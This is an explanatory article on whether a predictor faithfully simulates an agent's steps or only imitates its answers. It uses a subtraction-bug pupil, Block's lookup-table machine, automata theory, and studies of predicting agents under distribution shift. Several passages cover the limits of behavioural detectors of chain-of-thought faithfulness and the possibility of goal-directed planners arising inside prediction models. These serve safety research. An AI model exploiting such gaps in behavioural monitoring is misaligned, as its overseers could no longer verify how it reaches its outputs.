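# Using distribution shift to tell whether a model simulates an agent or only imitates its answers

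## What is the difference between simulating an agent and imitating its answers?

A model that learns to predict what an agent will do, mistakes included, might carry out the steps by which the agent reaches its answers, or it might follow different rules that give the same answers on the problems in its training data. One proposal for telling these cases apart is to use distribution shift. Researchers change the problems so that both model and agent face something unlike the training data, such as a deeper puzzle, an altered rule or a new incentive, and check whether their answers still match. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about the underlying question since the 1960s, asking what it takes for a computer program to solve a problem the way a person does rather than just reach the same result.

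The *target agent* is the person or system whose behaviour someone wants to predict. A *predictor* is a model that learns from examples of that behaviour to assign a probability to each thing the target agent might do next. Because agents make mistakes, a good predictor has to capture the *error distribution*, which is how often the target agent makes each possible mistake on each kind of problem. A predictor is a *faithful simulation* if it reaches its predictions by carrying out the target agent's own steps, at a stated level of detail. It is a *surrogate* if it matches the target agent's answers on some set of problems using different steps.

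### A pupil who never borrows

School subtraction gives a clear example. In the 1970s, a group at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman tried to build a computer tutor that could work out what was wrong with a child's arithmetic. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes one common error, in which the child subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists this error as "smaller-from-larger", with the example 81 − 38 = 57.

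Given 52 − 17, a pupil with this habit sees 2 and 7 in the units column and writes 5, then sees 5 and 1 in the tens column and writes 4. The pupil answers 45 instead of 35.

We can build two predictors of this pupil. The faithful simulation works column by column, as the pupil does. The surrogate first subtracts correctly, borrowing where it must. If the bottom units digit is larger than the top one, it then adds twice the difference, which gives 35 + 2 × (7 − 2) = 45.

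| Problem | Correct answer | Faithful simulation | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 | 35 | units 5, tens 4: 45 | 35 + 2 × 5 = 45 |
| 81 − 38 | 43 | units 7, tens 5: 57 | 43 + 2 × 7 = 57 |
| 80 − 27 | 53 | units 7, tens 6: 67 | 53 + 2 × 7 = 67 |
| 48 − 15 | 33 | units 3, tens 3: 33 | 33 + 0 = 33 |

The two predictors agree on every two-digit problem whose bottom number is no larger than the top, not only on these four. If the top number has digits a and b and the bottom number has digits c and d, the pupil's answer is 10(a − c) + |b − d| and the correct answer is 10(a − c) + (b − d). The pupil's answer is therefore too large by 2(d − b) when b is less than d and correct otherwise, and this difference is exactly what the surrogate adds. There are 4,095 such problems, and the pupil gets 1,620 of them wrong.

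Adding some randomness changes nothing. Brown and VanLehn distinguish a *bug*, a precisely defined faulty version of a procedure, from a slip, where a child does something unintended. Suppose a pupil follows the bug nine times in ten and borrows properly the tenth time. The error distribution for 52 − 17 is then 45 with probability 0.9 and 35 with probability 0.1. The faithful simulation reproduces it by switching between two procedures, and the surrogate reproduces it by adding its correction nine times in ten. A million more two-digit answers from this pupil would not help anyone decide between them. (Longer problems are another matter, since the surrogate's correction looks only at the units column.)

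Even if a model gets a student's answers right, a teacher also needs it to get the steps right, because the steps are what need fixing. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) aimed to explain why a student makes a mistake, not just identify it. Their 1977 report describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his addition errors were random. He was following a rule: whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit, so he got 3191 for 2975 + 1828. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing 4 for 8 × 6, which someone with only a table of his wrong additions would have had no reason to expect.

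People also build surrogates without meaning to. Brown and colleagues wrote a game called BUGGY, in which a program plays a pupil with a hidden bug and a team of teachers sets it problems until they think they can describe the bug. One team saw that the program's answer to 17 + 5 was 13. After trying a couple of similar problems, they concluded that the pupil adds the carry digit to the units digit of the column total, so that 7 + 5 = 12 becomes 1 + 2 = 3 in the units column. The rule fitted everything they had seen. Then BUGGY tested them on 21 + 39, where their rule gives 51, but the program's answer was 15. A pupil who adds all the digits regardless of column would give both 13 and 15. The researchers remark that the team's test problems had been too much like the opening example, which they call a poor diagnostic strategy.

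### Same answers or same steps

Philosophers of psychology call two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote about the distinction in 1968, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made it central to his account of the mind in 1984. Critics have since held Centaur, a language model of human choice, to the stronger standard. Nobody can compare two trained predictors on every possible input, so it is useful to speak of *behavioural equivalence*, which is agreement in outputs on a stated set or distribution of problems. A related term, *algorithmic fidelity*, means agreement in the steps that produce the outputs. The two subtraction predictors are behaviourally equivalent on two-digit problems, but only one of them has algorithmic fidelity to the pupil.

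The distinction between a simulation and a surrogate depends on what counts as a step. The pupil might get from 7 and 2 to 5 by memory or by counting on fingers. The faithful simulation might instead look up the answer in a stored table, and it is unclear whether that would make it a surrogate.

Brown and colleagues met this problem in their own software. The computer's way of looking up a subtraction fact must differ from the child's, they wrote, but what matters for the model is that the look-up returns the same value and is called at the same points. They left lower-level details out of the model, but could add a new procedure to the diagram if one later turned out to matter. The simulation is therefore faithful down to the level of columns, but doesn't cover how the child finds each fact, such as by counting on fingers. At the higher level of "reads two numbers and writes one", even the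 surrogate does what the child does. A claim that a predictor simulates its target therefore means very little unless the person making it specifies the level.

Pylyshyn (1984), in the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, thought researchers could not freely choose the level of description. He repeated a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had studied people solving problems aloud, that a description can be too coarse or too fine. If it is too coarse, such as "the pupil subtracts badly", the real problem-solving happens unseen inside one of its steps. If it is too fine, such as a record of every pencil stroke, each step looks arbitrary because the reason for it lies in a higher-level plan.

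Pylyshyn's own remedy was to look for the basic operations of the mind in question, its *functional architecture*, and to describe the procedure in terms of those. He proposed two tests. One uses indicators such as reaction time. If two processes are the same, the time they take should grow in the same way as problems get harder. The other requires that a basic operation stay the same when the person's goals and beliefs change. If it changes with them, it contains a more complicated process and needs to be broken down further. Both tests can show that a supposed step has smaller steps inside it, but neither can show that the analysis has gone far enough.

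Evidence about steps can come from people thinking aloud, from eye movements, or from errors. Pylyshyn cites the BUGGY work, in which researchers inferred many detailed rules from children's wrong answers alone. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about inner workings from behaviour. But *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that nobody can choose between rival computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correlate with types of brain state, so mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain.

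According to Pylyshyn's chapter, a machine runs a procedure *directly* only if it has a built-in operation for every step. If it has to build a step from other operations, it first emulates a different machine, and that emulated machine runs the procedure. A neural network has no built-in operation for "take the smaller digit from the larger", only multiplications, additions and a few simple functions on long lists of numbers. Any faithful simulation of the pupil inside a network would therefore run on an emulated machine, several levels above the arithmetic.

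*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, by David Chalmers, offers a criterion for when a physical system runs a computation. The system's physical states must fall into groups that match the computation's formal states one to one, and each group must cause the next in the way the computation prescribes. A system running the pupil's procedure on 52 − 17 would need a state that stands for "units column gives 5", another for "tens column gives 4", and a causal path from both to the answer. The surrogate would instead have a state that stands for 35, which the pupil never computes.

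### Predicting errors without making them

The argument moved into AI safety with large language models. Developers first train these models only to predict text. Given a passage, usually from the internet, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues against the common view that a model trained to imitate human writing could never become more capable than the writers.

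His main point is that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The writer picked the primes and multiplied them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. Similarly, if a page lists scrambled codes, each followed by its original text, the writer only had to run the scrambling function, while the predictor has to reverse it. More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model would need more information than the scientists had beforehand. Some passages also took their authors hours or days to write, while the model must predict each token in a fixed number of internal steps.

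Yudkowsky also argues that models are trained to predict which errors people will make, not to be error-prone themselves. Someone who knows you well enough to predict your errors need not share your confusions. He compares such a predictor to an actress who plays you, errors included, without being as error-prone as you are. The subtraction surrogate is a very simple predictor of this kind, since it has the correct answer before it gives the pupil's wrong one.

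He concludes that the task of a GPT (the family of language models behind ChatGPT) is harder than being a human. He would be surprised if such models ended up thinking the way humans do in order to perform it, so he expects what this field calls surrogates instead.

The examples are weaker evidence here than they seem. As one commenter pointed out, predicting a text is harder than writing it when the text gives the outcome before the process that led to it, as with the primes. When the text follows the order in which things happened, a predictor can succeed by repeating the writer's steps. The pupil's worksheet follows this order, with the problem before the answer, and so does much of the human behaviour that researchers want to predict. The hardness argument does not rule out faithful simulation in those cases.

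Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted that "predictor" is the best description of a GPT, and expected it to think in ways very unlike humans. But he said the training objective alone doesn't settle whether the model reasons well by its own methods and uses the results to guess people's next words, or whether its useful reasoning comes from predicting the steps a person would write down. He proposed asking the model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict a human who reasons step by step about the same question. If the second request produces better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from having copied human reasoning steps, which lead to correct conclusions in the model for the same reason that they do in people. He guessed that each request would do better in some respects, because the model also has a lot of tacit knowledge about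 news stories that people lack. He allowed that a perfect predictor would not need to copy anyone, but he expected AI to transform the world long before it came near perfection, and said the question would be empirical until then.

The same thread uses an analogy to explain why the difficulty of *perfect* prediction shows little about how an imperfect predictor works. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, you see your opponent's move in advance, but it is encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard, but a program that wins a third of its games hasn't broken it.

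A longer reply on the page disputes the step from "harder task" to "different thinking". It argues that human brains also spend their time predicting, and that predicting sensory input is also a task without an upper limit. People and GPTs differ instead in the data they see and the limits they work under. The reply then argues that a predictor with limited resources has to economise. Predicting random errors one by one isn't worth the effort, but the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to emulate the process that produced them. If so, training will tend to find faithful simulations, at least of people's regular mistakes.

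The smaller-from-larger bug is highly systematic, but whether simulating it is the simpler solution depends on what else the model has had to learn. Considered alone, the pupil's procedure is simpler, because it takes only two single-digit differences, while the surrogate needs the whole method of subtraction, including borrowing, and then a correction. But a language model's training text is full of correct arithmetic, so it needs a correct subtraction routine anyway. Once it has one, a small patch for this pupil could add less complexity than a second routine. Neither side of the exchange can settle which solution is simpler by reasoning alone.

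Yudkowsky later narrowed his claim. He wrote that he had been answering people who thought imitation limits a model to human ability, and he agreed that a general ranking of the two tasks by difficulty would be false. A reviewer on the page of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought in 2024 that the question was losing practical relevance, since developers now add synthetic data and reinforcement learning to the prediction of human text. That is a fair point about the limit on ability, but it matters less for the question of simulation, because further training does not erase what a model learned while predicting people, and some researchers build models of human behaviour on purpose.

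### Why it matters for AI alignment

The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much human text comes from people who want something, such as a negotiator whose words are recorded in a transcript. A model that faithfully simulated her planning would represent her aim, consider several offers, estimate how the other side would react to each, and pick the one that served her best. If good prediction requires this goal-directed process, then training on prediction alone could produce it inside the model, although no developer asked for it. But nothing in the model needs to pursue a goal if a surrogate is enough, such as a rule that negotiators tend to lower their demands by a tenth after a refusal.

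Whether a simulation of the negotiator includes a search for the best offer depends on how detailed the simulation is. One that reproduces only the outline of her behaviour (she opens high and concedes slowly) contains no such search. If the model does simulate a planner, that planner can act on the world only through the words the model outputs, so the danger depends on what people connect those words to. A model that can send emails and spend money can do more harm than one that only fills in transcripts.

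A surrogate isn't necessarily safe either, because it may have abilities that the agent it predicts lacks. In the subtraction example, the surrogate can do the subtraction that the pupil gets wrong. Similarly, a predictor of a mediocre negotiator might contain a better model of bargaining than she has, and a user who asked it for the best offer, instead of the one she would likely make, might get it.

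## Must two predictors that agree on familiar problems part on new ones?

The faithful simulation and the surrogate of the subtraction pupil give the same answer to all 4,095 two-digit problems. They may or may not disagree on a longer problem, depending on what the surrogate computes, because a problem being new doesn't by itself make two predictors disagree. But if the new problems also appeared in the old mix, there is a limit to how quickly agreement can fall as the mix changes.

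### How far agreement carries over

Suppose two predictors each assign a probability to every answer the pupil might write to a problem x. To get their disagreement on x, written d(x), we take the gap between their probabilities for each answer, add up the gaps, and halve the total. If one predictor gives 45 a probability of 0.9 and 35 a probability of 0.1, while the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2, both gaps are 0.1, so d(x) is 0.1. In general, d(x) is 0 if the predictors assign the same probabilities and 1 if no answer gets a positive probability from both. If each predictor always names a single answer, d(x) is 0 when their answers match and 1 when they differ.

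Now let P be a distribution of problems, with P(x) as the frequency of problem x. The expected disagreement under P is the average of d(x), weighted by those frequencies:

D_P = Σ P(x) × d(x)

Two predictors are behaviourally equivalent relative to P, to within e, if D_P is no more than e. D_P can also compare a predictor with the pupil, who also has some probability of writing each answer. If two predictors each disagree with the pupil by at most 0.05% under P, they disagree with each other by at most 0.1%, because the gap between them can't exceed the sum of their gaps from the pupil.

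Suppose a test then draws its problems from another distribution, Q. Let M be a number such that no problem is more than M times as frequent under Q as under P. Then:

D_Q = Σ Q(x) × d(x) ≤ Σ M × P(x) × d(x) = M × D_P ≤ M × e

The first inequality replaces each new frequency with a number at least as large, which cannot lower the total because d(x) is never negative.

If two predictors differ on e = 0.1% of training problems, and no problem is more than M = 100 times as common under Q as in training, they differ on at most 10% of test problems. This limit can be reached. Suppose the predictors differ on exactly the sums with a zero in the top number, which make up 0.1% of the training worksheets. They will differ on 10% of a new worksheet if one sum in ten has a zero on top, and on none of it if the teacher leaves those sums out. At M = 1,000 the limit rises to 100%, so the predictors could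 disagree on every test problem.

Nobody knows e exactly, of course. A tester who compares two single-answer predictors on 3,000 problems drawn at random from P, and finds no difference, can be about 95% confident that e is below 0.1%. (If it were 0.1%, a clean run of 3,000 would happen about 5% of the time.)

M is also hard to keep small, because it depends on the single problem whose frequency rises most. Few long passages of text occur twice, so a test on exact passages would almost always include some that were missing from training. A tester can avoid this by counting kinds of problem, such as "needs a borrow in the units column", instead of individual problems. But the bound then holds only if the mix of problems within each kind stays the same, which is an extra assumption the tester has to defend.

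For a problem that never occurs under P, no value of M is large enough, so there is no bound. Given any predictor, we can build a second one that copies it on every problem in P and writes 0 on everything else. These two never disagree under P, but they can differ on every problem missing from it. If such problems make up a share q of the test and M is large enough for the rest, the best guarantee is that the disagreement is at most M × e + q. In the example above, adding three-digit sums until they make up 5% of the test would raise the limit from 10% to 15%.

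It is reasonable to expect that training won't produce the predictor that writes 0 on every unfamiliar problem, but that expectation comes from experience with learning methods, not from the agreement under P. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general difficulty "underspecification", meaning that one training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently in use.

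### The pupil beyond two digits

On 524 − 187, the pupil gets 4, 6 and 3 in the three columns and writes 463. The surrogate calculates 337 and adds its units correction of 6 to get 343, so the two disagree on this problem.

The two predictors disagree on every three-digit problem in which the bottom tens digit is larger than the top one. This is true of 162,000 of the 405,450 three-digit problems whose bottom number is no larger than the top, so a surrogate that was perfect on two-digit problems gets about two in five of the three-digit ones wrong.

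Extending the surrogate's correction to every column is a small change that removes the disagreement. Wherever the bottom digit is larger, the surrogate adds twice the difference between the digits, multiplied by the column's place value. For 524 − 187, it starts from the correct answer, 337, and adds 2 × (7 − 4) = 6 for the units and 2 × (8 − 2) × 10 = 120 for the tens. This gives 337 + 6 + 120 = 463, the same answer as the pupil's.

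This version gives the same answer as the pupil on every subtraction problem, however long. As in the units column of a two-digit problem, the pupil's digit in any column is the top digit minus the bottom one, plus twice the difference if the bottom digit is larger. The pupil's full answer is the sum of these digits, each multiplied by its place value. In that sum, the top-minus-bottom parts add up to the correct answer, and the doubled differences add up to exactly what the surrogate adds. The two predictors therefore compute the same function, although the surrogate still works out 337 on the way and the pupil never does.

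New problems can also fail to distinguish the cruder, units-only surrogate from the pupil. In base eight, the digits run from 0 to 7 and a 1 in the second column is worth eight, so the correct answer to 52 − 17 is 33. The pupil still writes 45, because someone who never borrows doesn't use the value of a column. The surrogate adds ten, written 12 in base eight, to 33 and also gets 45. Even a surrogate that kept working in base ten would answer 35 + 10 = 45.

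| Problem | Correct answer | Pupil | Surrogate correcting units only | Surrogate correcting every column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 524 − 187 | 337 | 463 | 343 | 463 |
| 52 − 17 in base eight | 33 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A single three-digit sum in base ten can rule out the units-only surrogate. A full worksheet of two-digit sums in base eight would not help identify which predictor produced the answers, even though most people probably see a change of base as more novel than an extra digit.

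*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found a similar unevenness in a small neural network trained to predict house prices in California. Eshbaugh fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Here the network represents the target agent, and the formula is a surrogate for it. Training used only the middle 80% of the income range. Eshbaugh measured fidelity, the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the formula reproduces, both within that range and on the tenths of the data with the lowest and highest incomes.

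The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 in the middle range and stayed there in the highest-income tenth, but it fell to 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth. Both tails lay outside the training data. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's output being highly nonlinear at low incomes, where a linear formula can't match it.

That explanation may be right, but the score doesn't establish it. This kind of fidelity measures disagreement relative to the spread of the network's own predictions, so it also drops when the spread shrinks. If the squared disagreement stays at 0.05 while the variance of the predictions halves from 0.14 to 0.07, fidelity falls from 0.64 to 0.29, although the formula is no further from the network than before. The formula also started with a fidelity of only 0.65, far from behavioural equivalence with the network, so the experiment can't show how a near-perfect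 match would hold up.

The same experiment shows that matching the network closely is different from predicting prices accurately. In the middle range, the formula predicted actual prices worse than the network did, as one would expect of a rough copy. In the highest-income tenth, it predicted them better than the network did, although its fidelity to the network had hardly changed. That improvement does not make the formula a better guide to what the network will answer, mistakes included.

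### How long a problem must be to show a difference

The units-only surrogate and the pupil did not differ until the problems had a third digit. For simple machines, mathematicians can work out in advance how long a problem must be to reveal such a difference. The theory goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, on what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. The machines have a fixed number of internal states. At each step, a machine takes in one symbol, puts out another, and moves to a new state that depends only on the input and its current state.

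The entry *Automata, experiments with*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the central result. If a machine has r states and no two of them behave alike on all inputs, then for any two states, some input of r − 1 symbols will tell them apart. No smaller number is enough for every machine.

The argument first groups together states that respond alike to every one-symbol input. This gives at least two groups, since otherwise all the states would behave alike on all inputs. It then repeats this with inputs of two symbols, then three, and so on, splitting any group whose states respond differently. If a round splits nothing, no later round will either. Each round that splits a group adds at least one more, and r states can form at most r groups, so the sorting must finish by inputs of length r − 1.

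Two separate machines can be treated as a single machine with two unconnected parts. If one has m states and the other has n, and their behaviour differs on any input, then it differs on some input of at most m + n − 1 symbols.

Subtraction fits this scheme if each symbol is a column of two digits, read from the right. The pupil needs only one state, because nothing in one column affects the next. Correct subtraction needs two, for "borrowed" and "not borrowed". The units-only surrogate needs those two and a starting state. Adding twice the difference in the units column cancels the borrow, so this surrogate in effect applies the pupil's rule to the first column and subtracts correctly after that. Together the pupil and the surrogate have four states, so any disagreement between them must show within three columns.

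Two columns are enough to make the pupil and the surrogate differ. If the units column is 4 over 7 and the tens column is 2 over 8, the pupil writes 6 in the tens and the surrogate writes 4. A two-digit worksheet never contains this pair of columns, because the bottom number would be larger than the top (24 − 87). The hundreds column in 524 − 187 only keeps the top number larger.

The sorting gives a different result for the surrogate that corrects every column. This surrogate's procedure keeps track of a borrow and a correction, but the two always cancel, so its states respond alike to every possible column and the sorting never splits them. No experiment with inputs and outputs can distinguish this surrogate from the pupil, which is a one-state machine.

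The guarantee also requires the experimenter to know the number of states, or at least an upper limit on it. Without that knowledge, no algorithm can identify every machine from its responses, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry. For example, a predictor might follow the pupil's rule for forty columns and subtract correctly from the forty-first. Its answers would match the pupil's on every problem of up to forty digits, so a tester who stopped there would have no warning of the change.

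A limit on input length may not help much if it is huge. A network whose state consisted of only 300 on-off values would have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, and nobody could type an input that long. The theorem also covers only machines that always respond the same way to the same sequence of inputs, which excludes a pupil who follows the bug nine times in ten. A tester who can't see inside the machines learns that a short revealing input exists, but not which one it is. Even three-column inputs number a million, since each column of two digits has 100 possibilities.

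### Same answers all the way

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a surrogate could, in principle, match something as complicated as a person on every test anyone might give. He was arguing against the idea that a system counts as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever someone types to it.

Block imagined a machine for typed conversations of up to an hour. A typist can produce only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's contributions are all sensible, and records the list on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin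 with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is up. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, perhaps using a psychological theory of her.

According to Block, this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The argument requires only that the number of possible inputs in a fixed time be finite. Block thought this held for sight and the other senses too, because an intelligent being could have eyes that deliver pictures made of black and white dots, and an hour of such pictures has a finite number of possible sequences.

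A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the conclusion and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. Whichever view of intelligence is right, the tape and the aunt reach the same replies by different steps, and only that matters for comparing a surrogate with a faithful simulation. If the programmers also recorded how often Aunt Bertha would give each reply, the machine could reproduce her error distribution as well.

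The tape runs out after an hour, so a conversation that continues into the sixty-first minute exposes the machine. Block answered that the programmers could prepare a tape for a test of any given length. That is correct, but each such tape would still fail some longer test.

Such tables quickly become too large to be practical. A table of the pupil's answers needs 4,095 entries for two-digit problems, 405,450 for three-digit problems and about 4 × 10^19 for ten-digit problems, while the pupil's rule stays the same length. If a predictor does well on randomly chosen ten-digit problems, it almost certainly isn't looking them up, so its answers alone give evidence about its inner workings. But this test rules out only surrogates that need a lot of storage. The surrogate that corrects every column is about as compact as the ordinary method of subtraction, and it also passes.

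Another of Block's examples shows that it may take a specific change to expose an imitator. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and seems to play brilliantly because he copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. No position would expose him, however strange, since a grandmaster supplies every move he makes, but taking away one of the boards would.

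A surrogate needn't match its target everywhere to survive a test, either. It only has to match on the problems that the tester is able to set. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, prove a theorem of this kind about chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. They call this reasoning faithful if it produces the answer. If the answer comes from somewhere else and the written reasoning has no effect on it, they call the mechanism epiphenomenal. ("Faithful" here relates a model's written reasoning to its own computation, not a predictor to a target agent.)

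One way to check whether a model's reasoning is faithful is to intervene, for instance by cutting the reasoning short or adding a hint to the question, and record how the model responds. A *behavioural detector* turns these responses into a score for how faithful the reasoning is. By the theorem, if a faithful and an epiphenomenal mechanism respond identically to every intervention in the detector's set, the detector must give both the same score, because the score depends only on the recorded responses.

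The result assumes only that the detector uses no other information, so we can learn little from it about any particular pair of mechanisms. If the interventions include only two-digit sums, the units-only surrogate is indistinguishable from the pupil, but adding three-digit sums makes it possible to tell them apart. Mohammad and colleagues likewise conclude that a larger detector, or more data from the same interventions, can't resolve the ambiguity, but that a wider set of interventions or evidence about the model's internal states might.

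In their experiments, they ran several detectors on 14,996 pieces of written reasoning and changed features, such as the wording, that should not have affected the verdict. The verdicts often flipped, but over 80% of this instability came from random variation between runs, which would have been there without any change. They had predicted that the changes would account for flips in more than 25% of cases, but found 5% for one existing detector and 7.4% for their own. Two predictors that seem to disagree on new problems may likewise be showing differences that two runs of the *same* predictor would show.

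### What an agent's past leaves open

So far the tester has had the pupil's answer to each new problem to compare against. With a real target agent, a tester might hope to infer the new answers from the agent's past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how far this can succeed.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent has a *world model*, an account of what causes what, and always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer can't see the model but knows the utility and has data on the outcomes of every possible decision in the training environment. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its model gets the effects of each decision in that environment exactly right. They intend the world model as a mathematical description that fits the agent's behaviour, and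 make no claim about how the agent works inside.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among these, B works for everyone and A for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. Overall, B succeeds with 60% of patients and A with 40%, so the AI prefers B. Now suppose the AI must treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all the first group's blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

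The data don't determine whether A or B is the better choice, though B seems the obvious guess. The 60% may differ from the first group in ways nobody recorded, such as fitness, and nobody has seen how they respond at the new blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both reproduce the training data exactly. In one, B would work for 80% of patients on the second drug and A for 20%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. An AI with the first model chooses B, and an AI with the second chooses A.

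Under B, successes in the first group make up 40% of all patients, and treatment could succeed or fail for the other 60%, so B's success rate is between 40% and 100%. Under A, successes in the first group make up 20% of all patients, so the rate is between 20% and 80%. B could therefore be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better.

When a shift fixes a variable at a known value, as this one does, the observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative's worst case is better than that decision's best case. Here the observer can't rule out either treatment. If the first group had made up 90% of the training patients, with the same success rates, B would have worked for at least 90% and A for at most 55%, so the observer could have ruled out A. This holds whenever the first group makes up more than two thirds of the training patients. As with the factor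 M, the result depends on how common the new situation already was in training.

Data from several environments can narrow the range, but weaker assumptions widen it. If the AI's model may be wrong about the training environment by up to 0.1 on the measure of disagreement defined earlier, B's worst case worsens from 40 points behind A to 55. If the AI pursues some measure of its own, and the observer knows only that this measure registers health at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, the bound on B's worst case is 64 points behind A. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's measure relates to health, the observer again can't rule out any possibility. The same happens if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, because then no amount of training data rules out any decision.

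Some of the AI agent's beliefs stay hidden even without a shift. For example, an observer might ask whether the AI believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can never show either that the AI believes the outcome would have differed or that it believes the two outcomes would have been close.

A predictor of the medical AI could contain either world model and still have a perfect record on the training patients. Giving the second drug to everyone would lead the two predictors to predict opposite treatments. But nobody can tell from the record which predictor is right, so the tester has to put the AI itself in the new situation and see what it chooses.

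## What would a fair test look like?

Suppose a tester can put the target agent in the new situation and record what it does. Comparing the agent's answers with a predictor's is a test of simulation only if the tester writes down rival predictors in advance, finds problems on which they disagree, gets fresh answers to those problems from the agent, scores predictors on how well they match the agent's mistakes, and checks that the problems were absent from the training data.

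### Five requirements

The claim that a predictor simulates the pupil doesn't by itself predict any particular answers. The tester needs at least two explicit rival hypotheses, one that the predictor carries out the pupil's steps and another that it reaches the same answers on familiar questions some other way. The tester also has to write down what answers each hypothesis predicts before collecting new data, because it is easy to find an explanation afterwards that fits any result.

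Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) took this precaution in *Same physical state, different collective dynamics*. They placed 17 agents on a circle and let a language model choose each agent's moves. Agents run by a GPT model synchronized when they read one kind of description of the others' positions, but not with two other kinds. Before repeating the experiment with Anthropic's Claude, the researchers set separate criteria for whether the description mattered and whether it mattered in the same direction. They also listed a reversal as a possible result, which is what they found with Claude. Under a single loose criterion, the same data could have been read as either a successful or a failed replication. The researchers kept the plans in their own records rather than a public registry, so outsiders have to take the dates partly on trust.

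The test problems must also be ones on which the rivals give different answers. 524 − 187 distinguishes the pupil from the units-only surrogate, because the pupil gives 463 and the surrogate gives 343. No problem distinguishes the pupil from the surrogate that corrects every column, so a tester who takes that rival seriously needs another kind of evidence.

The tester has to collect new answers from the target agent, because neither the correct answer nor the tester's intuition shows what the agent would do. Some tests of Centaur, the language model of human choice, lacked human answers to the altered problems. The agent and the predictor should also get the problem in the same form. If the tester tidies up the problem before giving it to the predictor, that change alone could make their answers disagree. Ezaki and colleagues showed the GPT model 48 arrangements of agents, each in all three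 descriptions. On the measure of disagreement d(x), which runs from 0 to 1, the model's answers to two descriptions of the same arrangement differed by 0.344 on average. Adding irrelevant text to one description shifted its answers by 0.414.

The same experiment shows why the agent should answer more than once. Two batches of the GPT model's answers to the same description differed by 0.092. A gap of that size between agent and predictor would not show a real difference between them, because the agent's own answers vary by as much.

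The score should reward a predictor for giving high probability to what the agent did, whether or not that was correct. The usual score is the *negative log-likelihood*, where lower is better. The tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the agent's answer, changes its sign, and averages over the problems. If the pupil writes 463 for 524 − 187, a predictor that gave 463 a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 on that problem. A predictor that gave 0.9 to the correct answer, 337, and only 0.05 to 463 scores 3.00. Counting correct answers would rank the second predictor higher.

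Even a perfect predictor can't score zero if the agent is partly random. For the pupil who follows the bug nine times in ten, the best possible average score is 0.33, so the tester should compare predictors with that figure. Each predictor should also assign every possible answer at least a little probability, because its score would be infinite if the pupil even once gave an answer with zero probability.

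Finally, if the training data included the agent's answers to the test problems, the predictor could repeat them. Withholding some of the answers is not enough if the data still contains other answers to the same problems. For a predictor that learned from web text, the tester usually can't search the training data, and any well-known experiment may well be in it. Generating new problems at random from a large supply, such as the 4 × 10^19 ten-digit subtractions, is safer. The bound on how fast agreement can decline also doesn't apply to a problem that never occurred in training.

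### When the agent changes and when it doesn't

Results are easiest to interpret if each new problem differs from a familiar one in only one way. The tester can then check whether the agent's behaviour changed by more than it varies between repeats, and whether the predictor's behaviour changed too.

| Target agent | Predictor | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| changes | changes the same way | evidence against every rival that forecast something else |
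| changes | stays the same or changes differently | evidence against simulation, if the predictor had the agent's information |
| stays the same | changes | evidence against simulation, with the same proviso |
| stays the same | stays the same | very little, unless some rival forecast a change |

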